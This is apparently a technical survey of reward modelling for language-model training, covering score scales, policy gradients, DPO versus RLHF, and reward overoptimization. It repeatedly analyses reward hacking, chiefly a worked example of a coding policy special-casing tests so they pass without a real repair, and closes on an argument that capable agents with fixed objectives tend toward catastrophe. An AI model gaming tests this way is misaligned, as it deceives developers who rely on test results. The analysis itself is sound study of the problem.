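If the worst, middle and best results score 0, 1 and 3, a gamble between the worst and the best is worth taking over a certain middle result when the chance of the best is above one third. If they score 0, 1 and 1.5, the chance has to be above two thirds. Both sets of scores rank the results in the same order, so for any chance in between, the ranking alone does not determine what to do.

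Ordinal scores only rank results, while cardinal scores also measure the gaps between them, so that one improvement can be worth twice another. Decisions under uncertainty generally require cardinal scores. The developer could obtain them by asking the judge to choose between a sure result and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. The chance of the better result at which the judge stops preferring the sure one shows how large one gap is relative to the other. This is why the table lists choices between gambles as sufficient.

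In this example, a reward model that gives scores of 0, 1 and 3 and one that gives 0, 1 and 1.5 would both agree with every choice of an error-free judge. A test that counts how often a model puts the preferred item first would give both full marks. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a more accurate scorer would help tell them apart. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate measure of how well the predicted gaps between items correlate with the true ones. Outside simulations, though, the true gaps are usually unknown.

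Training a chatbot requires cardinal scores even without randomness, because the same policy answers every prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Which one a developer should choose depends on which prompt they care about more. But developers who disagree about that can still give the same answers when asked which reply to each prompt is better, so no algorithm that uses only those answers can choose correctly for all of them. Such trade-offs occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of DPO, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

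### How often people choose, and how much it matters

A noisy judge can settle these questions only if how often the judge picks one option over another reflects how much the difference between them matters. It might instead reflect how easy the difference is to see.

Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of replies. In the first, the replies differ only in that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one reply gives correct health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better reply almost every time in both pairs. If they do so 99% of the time in each, the Bradley–Terry rule puts both reward gaps at 4.6 points, as though correcting the spelling mattered as much as avoiding the danger. Conversely, a wrong dose that only a few readers notice would produce a small gap.

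Economists have long known that even the order of a person's preferences can't be inferred from how often they choose each option without some assumption about the noise (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018, *Time Will Tell*). Suppose x seems better to a person by 1 point on 60% of days, and y seems better by 3 points on the other 40%. The person picks x more often, although y is better by 0.6 points on average. The Bradley–Terry rule excludes such cases by assuming that the noise is symmetric and has the same form for every pair.

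Some evidence supports part of this assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite many experiments in which people judged brightness or loudness and were right more often when the difference was larger. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee found that people offered bets chose the better option more consistently when the estimated difference in value was larger. These results make it plausible that frequency tracks importance within one kind of decision. But a larger sum of money is both more valuable and easier to recognise as larger, so experiments with bets cannot separate value from ease of recognition. The two can differ in written answers, as the spelling example shows. A reward model for a chatbot also has to compare gaps in value across very different kinds of prompt.

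Developers seldom observe how often people prefer one reply to another. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically contain one comparison per pair of replies. The reward model has to estimate these frequencies from single choices about other, similar pairs, so the sizes of the gaps between its scores depend on how it generalises as well as on the noise in people's choices.

One way to answer these objections is to record how long people take to choose. People tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. In the example of x and y, the person would pick x slowly but y quickly, because y seems far better on the days they pick it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if people choose x more than half the time, and their choices of y are not too much faster than their choices of x, then x is at least as good on average, whatever the shape of the noise.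 Here the choices of y are much faster, so the test correctly does not rank x above y.

Response times help with lopsided noise but much less with the spelling example. A reader probably spots a misspelt word faster than a wrong dose, so speed may also measure how easy a difference is to see. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that response times are noisy and depend on the person and on how complex the task is. Their method therefore compares times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator, and fits larger gaps to the faster choices. It uses only the order of the gaps, which is enough to settle the even gamble, since the agent should take it if the gap between good and middling is the larger one.

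In their simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% of the data. However, the response times were also simulated, and were designed so that larger differences produced faster choices. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators instead of response time. Agreement is also a choice frequency, so the spelling objection fully applies to it.

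Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people directly how much a difference matters. They had five labellers state how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, for over 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better reply. In one test, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

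That result is the most relevant because it checks the gaps against a separate judgement about the trade-off. In full training, the two methods favoured the preferred reply about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% without. When the researchers weighted each pair by its stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on payments did worse on pairs that differed only in style, as one would expect if it had given up small improvements for larger ones. But the labellers never had to pay, and the method assumes that each extra dollar means the same to them however many they have already offered.

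## How a score changes the probability of an action

Training uses scores for finished attempts to change the probabilities of individual actions. Most methods do this by following a policy gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises its average score fastest.

### Sampling, scoring and comparing

In each round of training, the policy makes several attempts at a prompt and the scorer gives each one a number. The training program then subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt. Attempts that beat the baseline become more probable and attempts that fall short become less so, in proportion to the difference. For a reply y with score r(x, y) and baseline b,

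gradient = average of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The average is over replies sampled from the policy. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest.

Subtracting a baseline from the scores does not change the average gradient, because a policy's probabilities always add up to one and an equal push on every reply cancels out. But training uses only a handful of samples, so the cancellation is imperfect. If all scores lie between 8 and 10 and there is no baseline, every sampled reply gets a strong push upwards, and only the small differences between the pushes show which replies were better.

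PPO estimates the baseline with its value function. Simpler methods compare attempts at the same prompt. The leave-one-out method, which *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses, sets the baseline for each attempt to the average score of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, subtracts the average score of the whole group, which gives the same result up to a constant factor. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

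Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores changes how much each attempt counts. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a task that scores 1 or 0. If four pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

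### One score for every token

The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y | x) = log π(y_1 | x) + log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + …

The factor r(x, y) − b multiplies the whole sum, so every token in a good reply gets the same credit, including tokens that made no difference or made the reply worse. This is also true of GRPO, which uses the same baseline for every token in a reply. Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, training adjusts all the reasoning that came before it.

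Credit assignment means working out which actions contributed to a result. Giving every action in an attempt the same credit is right only on average. Suppose a coding agent sometimes opens an irrelevant file, and its attempts pass 60% of the time whether or not it does. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the baseline is 0.6, opening the file gets +0.4 in 60% of the attempts where it happens and −0.6 in the other 40%, which averages zero. But each of those attempts still makes opening the file more or less likely, even though it didn't affect the result, and a long attempt contains many such actions.

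### The repair example, step by step

In the repair example, an honest attempt to fix a program passes the tests 60% of the time, while special-casing the tests always passes them but repairs nothing. Suppose the policy attempts an honest repair 90% of the time and special-cases the tests the other 10%. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

A policy computes a number called a logit for each option. The option's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. If nothing else ties the logits together, the gradient on each one is the option's probability times its advantage:

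special-casing: 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = +0.036

honest repair: 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.64) = −0.036

Training therefore makes special-casing more common. If the score counted only real repairs, the expected score would be 0.54 and the gradients would be −0.054 and +0.054.

An honest attempt that passes gets an advantage of +0.36, the same as a special-cased one. An honest attempt that fails gets −0.64. Since honest attempts pass 60% of the time, their average advantage is 0.6 × 0.36 − 0.4 × 0.64 = −0.04. The failures therefore make the policy less likely overall to attempt honest repair, even though every honest success makes it more likely.

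The score changes the policy's probabilities fastest when the two options are equally common, and more slowly the rarer either one is. With exact gradients, a policy that starts out special-casing 1% of the time takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, and a policy that starts at 0% stays there.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy eventually moves, but it does not prevent the first step, because the penalty is at its minimum at the starting policy and so its gradient there is zero. If the policy can change only its choice between the two options, and not its skill at repair, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of special-casing by exp(0.4 / β). The probability of special-casing then rises from 10% to 20% with β = 0.5, and to 86% with β = 0.1.

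Better credit assignment would not correct a wrong score. When every command gets the same credit, each one in a special-cased attempt gets +0.36. With an exact value function, the expected score would be 0.64 before the agent chooses and 1 once it has decided to special-case, so the decision would get the whole +0.36 and the commands that carry it out would get nothing. This correctly identifies the decisive action, but because the score wrongly rewards special-casing, training would reinforce the bad decision more precisely.

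### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score. The policy gradient, however, depends on the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores good replies 0.51 and bad ones 0.50 ranks every such pair correctly. But if a policy chooses between one good and one bad reply with equal probability, the gradient on each logit is a hundredth of what scores of 1 and 0 would produce.

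In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) relate the speed of training to reward variance, the average squared distance between a reply's score and the policy's average score. When the variance is low, small changes to the policy hardly alter its average score, so the gradient is small. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the score used in training.

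Multiplying every score by a constant larger than one also raises the variance, so the researchers put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a reward model's scores have low variance for a policy if the large differences in score are between replies that the policy rarely writes. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another.

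Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow. They also prove that there is one that ranks almost every pair of replies wrongly but leads to much faster progress, because it gives one good reply a far higher score than all the others. Both results assume exact gradients and a policy that can adjust the probability of each reply separately, which no language model can do.

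In the experiments on language models, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement, and its score was treated as the true reward. A model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on several scorers, one of which ranked replies exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between scores. Training on that scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than training on learned scorers that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own replies correctly. In the first couple of passes over the data, one learned scorer raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the gains from the learned scorers levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall through overoptimization.

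After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of scorers, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about scorers in general. The slow progress of the policy trained on that scorer is stronger evidence that variance matters, because the scorer differs from ArmoRM only in the size of the gaps between its scores.

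### Choosing a reply and training a policy

Accuracy matters more when a developer uses the scorer without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the replies affects this choice, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best one to use.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy on a test predicts its performance in each use. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct reply and three wrong ones, and covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to questions from other benchmarks. The models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they picked.

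For training with PPO, the benchmark predicted much less. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and tested the results on nine tasks. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results. Some of these had started from a different fine-tuned version of the policy's base model, and others had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train their own, starting from a model in their policy's lineage, instead of simply using the top-scoring reward model.

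*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) had earlier called the general problem "objective mismatch". Developers fit a reward model to comparisons, train a policy to score higher on it, and then evaluate the policy in some third way, assuming that progress on one measure carries over to the others. The paper's example is a version of Llama 2, Meta's chat model, that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process. It is a position paper with no experiments. *RewardBench 2*, which Lambert also co-wrote, supplies some of the missing measurements.

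### Errors that harm and errors that help

An accuracy test also counts all mistakes equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead sort mistakes by their effect on training. They use the rule from the repair example, that a reply's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

| Error in the score | Usual effect on the true reward |
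|---|---|
| A bad reply scores higher than the best one | harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad reply |
| A common bad reply gets a middling score | harmful: training can stall on it |
| A reply gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | harmless, unless it is the best reply |
| A reply that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | harmless in a short enough run |
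| A common mediocre reply gets a low score | helpful: training moves past it sooner |

To see how the surprising result in the last row can occur, suppose the best reply has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and a mediocre reply has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many bad replies with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the logit of the best reply grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and that of the mediocre reply at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37. The mediocre reply's logit grows so much faster that the probability of the best reply falls. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1, its logit no longer grows, and the probability of the best reply rises from the start.

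With correct scores, the policy in such a case first concentrates on the mediocre reply. It then moves towards the best reply very slowly, because a policy that nearly always writes the same reply has almost no gradient. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best reply is rare enough at the start. Their proof treats replies as unrelated, but in a real network, training on one reply also changes the probability of similar ones. A mediocre reply that resembles the best one may therefore not delay learning it.

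Under this classification, special-casing is the most harmful kind of error because it scores 1 but is worth 0. But a policy that almost never special-cases will barely change in a short training run. For the same to hold in a longer run, special-casing must be rarer at the start. In the proof, the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

To test the theory, the researchers modified the accuracy measure so that it does not penalise a wrong ranking when all the worse replies score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable replies did not consistently help. The theory explains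 how errors can differ in their effects, but developers cannot yet rely on it to choose a reward model.

In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by using GRPO to train a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the reply with a verb. One scoring scheme gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the model found one constraint much easier at the start, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing score. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing score failed, so a developer would probably have to try both. Developers face the same choice when scoring a program that passes only some of its unit tests.

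### A policy as its own scorer

DPO, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate scorer, relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. What remains is the policy's implicit reward, which Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write as

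r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A reply has a high implicit reward, r̂, if training has made it much more probable than it was. DPO adjusts the policy to lower the usual loss for comparisons, −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l), where w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one. With β = 0.1, for DPO to predict a 73% chance that people prefer one reply to another, the odds between the two must change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The loss depends only on these odds, so it can fall while both replies become less probable.

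A separate reward model only has to score finished replies. A DPO policy has to represent the same preferences through the probability of each token, which depends on everything that may follow. Shi and colleagues give the value that each token needs:

q(token) = β log(average of exp(r / β) over the ways π_ref might continue)

Suppose that after a certain opening, the starting policy has a 10% chance of writing a reply that scores 1 and otherwise writes one that scores 0. The opening's value is then 0.16 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.1. To get this value right, the policy has to combine what people want with how well the starting policy can complete a reply from that opening.

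### Whether judging is easier than writing

In theory, training a policy through a reward model should give no better results than training it directly on human comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that the two methods produce equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences and training is perfect.

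In practice the two-stage route often does better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested both routes on summarising Reddit posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and loss. Ordinary DPO trained on the existing comparisons. The two-stage version, online DPO, had the policy write 25 new summaries of each post, then trained on a pair made up of the summaries a reward model scored highest and lowest. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the results against summaries written by people. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, ordinary DPO won 49.7% of the time and online DPO won 56.1%. Applying online DPO to the model already trained with ordinary DPO raised the win rate to 59.3% without new human data. Low reward variance cannot explain the difference, because the loss used only the order of the scores.

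Swamy and colleagues argue that fitting a scorer first can work better than DPO because verifying a solution is often easier than generating one. A good scorer may therefore be simpler than a good policy, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Fitting the scorer first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple scorer, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

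If that is right, the advantage should vanish where judging is no easier than writing, and the researchers tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other case, a summary's score depended on how many words it shared, in order, with a human-written summary that the model could not see. A scorer would have to know the hidden summary, and could then write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement here. Reward models smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task. This evidence is indirect, because cutting summaries to two words changes much besides the difficulty of writing them, and the researchers support their explanation partly by ruling out five others.

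Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They agree that implicit rewards tend to rank unfamiliar replies less well than a separate reward model does, as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found, but they deny that the cause is having to learn to write good replies. An implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ / β). With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, a policy that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving a right answer could learn to judge answers reliably and still have at most about a 1 in 45 million chance of giving a right one.

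One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A language model used as an implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it failed to produce a single valid route itself.

Razin and colleagues instead blame implicit rewards' reliance on particular words. Raising the implicit reward of one reply may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can lower it. In their tests on six language models, separate reward models usually did better than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated replies. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, implicit rewards did as well or better.

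The Hamiltonian result counts against the claim that a policy must learn to write well to judge well. It measures judging, so it does not refute the claim that two-stage training produces better policies. A model that recognises almost every valid route and produces none fits its comparisons very well but is useless as a policy. Training on a separate scorer could not easily have fixed this either, because the policy would have to produce a valid route by chance before training could make that route more probable.

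### When a model cannot represent the answer

Shi and colleagues make the same comparison by asking what each model can represent. A reward model may be too small to express what people want, and a policy may be too limited to act on it perfectly. The table gives their results for unlimited data and perfect training, with the KL penalty included in the measure of quality.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Which route gives the better policy? |
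|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both are optimal |
| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| no | no | equal if both can express the same preferences, otherwise either |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best available policy because it scores each one with the correct reward. DPO may find a worse one, since the policy that best predicts the comparisons need not earn the highest reward. New samples do not always fix this, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF passes its mistakes on to the policy, while DPO avoids them.

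Developers do not know which row applies to them. A policy has a harder function to represent than a reward model does, so a small reward model may be adequate where a policy of the same size would not be. InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy was therefore not necessarily a case that favoured DPO, even though its reward model had only 6 billion parameters. In small experiments with GPT-2, Shi and colleagues weakened each model in turn by freezing some of its layers, and the results matched the first three rows. When they weakened both, RLHF did worse than DPO, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

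When data is limited, a separate reward model can be more accurate than DPO, even if both models could represent the answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified two-token task in which the true reward depends on only k of a reply's d features. A reward model fitted to n comparisons can have an error of about √(k log d / n) or less, while DPO's error is at least about d / n. The reward model can take advantage of how few features matter, but DPO cannot because the token values it has to learn combine the reward with the starting policy's probabilities.

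But if 10 of 10,000 features are relevant, the reward model's bound is lower only up to about a million comparisons, ignoring constants. Beyond that, the two bounds no longer show which method is more accurate. The researchers' test used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, well below that limit, and the separate reward model outperformed the other method as the data became scarcer.

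## Why small scoring errors can lead to bad policies

A scorer can be right about almost everything a policy does before training and wrong about almost everything it does afterwards. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Developers measure a scorer's accuracy on one distribution of behaviour, typically that of the starting policy.
2. Training moves the policy towards behaviour with high scores.
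3. Some of that behaviour has a high score only because the scorer is wrong about it.
4. Training can therefore make the scorer's errors far more common, so its average accuracy at the start does not limit how much true value the policy loses.

In the repair example, the score is wrong only for special-cased programs. If the policy starts out special-casing 10% of the time, the score is right for 90% of the policy's programs. Once the policy always special-cases, the score is right for none of them, although the scorer has not changed.

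Accuracy offers some protection if the policy cannot move far. If training makes no attempt more than C times as probable as it was, an error rate of ε can grow to at most Cε. A policy whose attempts are all wrongly scored must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/ε) from the policy before training. That minimum is 2.3 for an error rate of 10% and 13.8 for an error rate of one in a million, so making the scorer 100,000 times more reliable makes the minimum only six times larger. Very rare errors still do little harm in a short training run.

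A KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy from its starting point. The table shows the best policy for different penalty weights β, assuming as before that the policy can change only how often it special-cases.

| Policy | Special-cases | Scorer is right | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Best with β = 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
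| Best with β = 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Best with no penalty | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Both penalised policies are worse than the starting policy, though the stronger penalty prevents most of the damage. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so a weight that holds back special-casing would also hold back a real improvement.

### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. A developer might hope to find an unhackable proxy that leaves things out but never ranks two policies in the wrong order.

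In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom equally avoids this as long as the robot cleans the same rooms every day, but that proxy is hackable too if robots can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine days in ten. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 1 against 0.9, although the second is worth more to the owner, at 1.9 against 1.

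Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is short for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Some mixture of these two policies matches any given policy's proxy value, and some mixture matches its true value. If the two mixtures had different proportions, a mixture in between would score higher than the given policy on one reward and lower on the other. The proportions must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards give the same ranking.

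Some useful unhackable proxy always exists if the policies are limited to a finite list. Limiting them to those with nearly the best proxy reward, or to almost deterministic ones, does not help.

The definition is strict, since a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never produce either of them. A robot trained on the attic-and-bedroom proxy would learn to clean both rooms, which is two-thirds of what its owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but researchers still have to measure how much true reward a policy loses in training.

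### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many tests, so the researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-N sampling.

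The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a / 2b, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation against them did less harm. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

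Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at each distance from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training earlier would. They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit another.

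Random noise in the scorer does not easily explain the fall in gold reward. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of each point is real. Noise of this kind wastes some of the optimisation but never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from, much as Christiano and colleagues explained the stuck game of Pong. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

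DPO has no separate scorer to exploit, but it produces similar curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven penalty weights and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, the models were often at their best after training on a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

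IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in DPO. For DPO and SLiC policies, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's writing.

### How much comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but no clean rule for how much better. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a rule by treating training as a selection problem.

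In their model, every possible reply has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (here σ is not the logistic function). Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the replies relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of replies, chosen without knowing the rewards. The starting policy picks a relevant reply without regard to its reward, so it earns the average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K. Its average gain then obeys

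gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit, and each has its own proof.

The reward of the starting policy's pick is a random draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality then shows that a policy within K of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the limit from K, σ√(2K).

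M limits the policy's expected gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

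Aouad and colleagues show how to get close to the upper bound. The developer takes about √(2M) replies and compares every pair to find their full ranking, and the policy then favours the highest-ranked relevant replies. For large budgets, the gain is about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the bound. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry rule, ranking replies by how often they win works just as well when M is large enough.

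The attainable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, so if K is large enough not to limit the gain, the gain rises to leading order by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The exact bound rises by 38% if every reply is relevant to every prompt, and by 80% if only one reply in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt.

The formula also suggests that the KL limit should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller limit leaves some of the data unused, and a larger one brings no further gain. Aouad and colleagues add that a larger limit risks overoptimization, but their model predicts that true reward will level off rather than fall. The scorer in their construction gives each reply its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. A fall requires a scorer that rates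 unfamiliar replies more highly than the data justify.

To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a fixed policy generated 8,192 replies. They then found the N at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold reward. They also tried reweighting the replies as an ideal KL-penalised policy would.

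For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results clearly rule out linear growth in √M or M, but they do not distinguish √(log M) from log M at this proxy size. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the fit was looser, at about 95–96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

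This is good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each fit used only ten proxies, and the largest N corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, so the experiment would have missed any peak beyond that. The gold scores for the four prompts the researchers examined were skewed, not normal, which suggests that the pattern does not depend closely on the model's assumptions. The experiment did not involve human judges or policy training.

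### Capable agents with fixed goals

In a closely related model, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a much more alarming conclusion. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Their argument rests on these premises:

- The developer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
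- The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.
- A policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's wishes is useless but fairly harmless. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over.
- An agent that skilfully pursues a goal unrelated to people's wishes does far worse, because it can bring about extreme outcomes.
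- Any particular outcome is rarely attainable, and the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.

They call a result catastrophic if its expected true value is below a threshold set between the value of the harmless policy and the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. To stay above the threshold, the scorer must contain a minimum amount of information about people's wishes:

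information ≥ (1 / p_att) · KL(threshold ‖ v)

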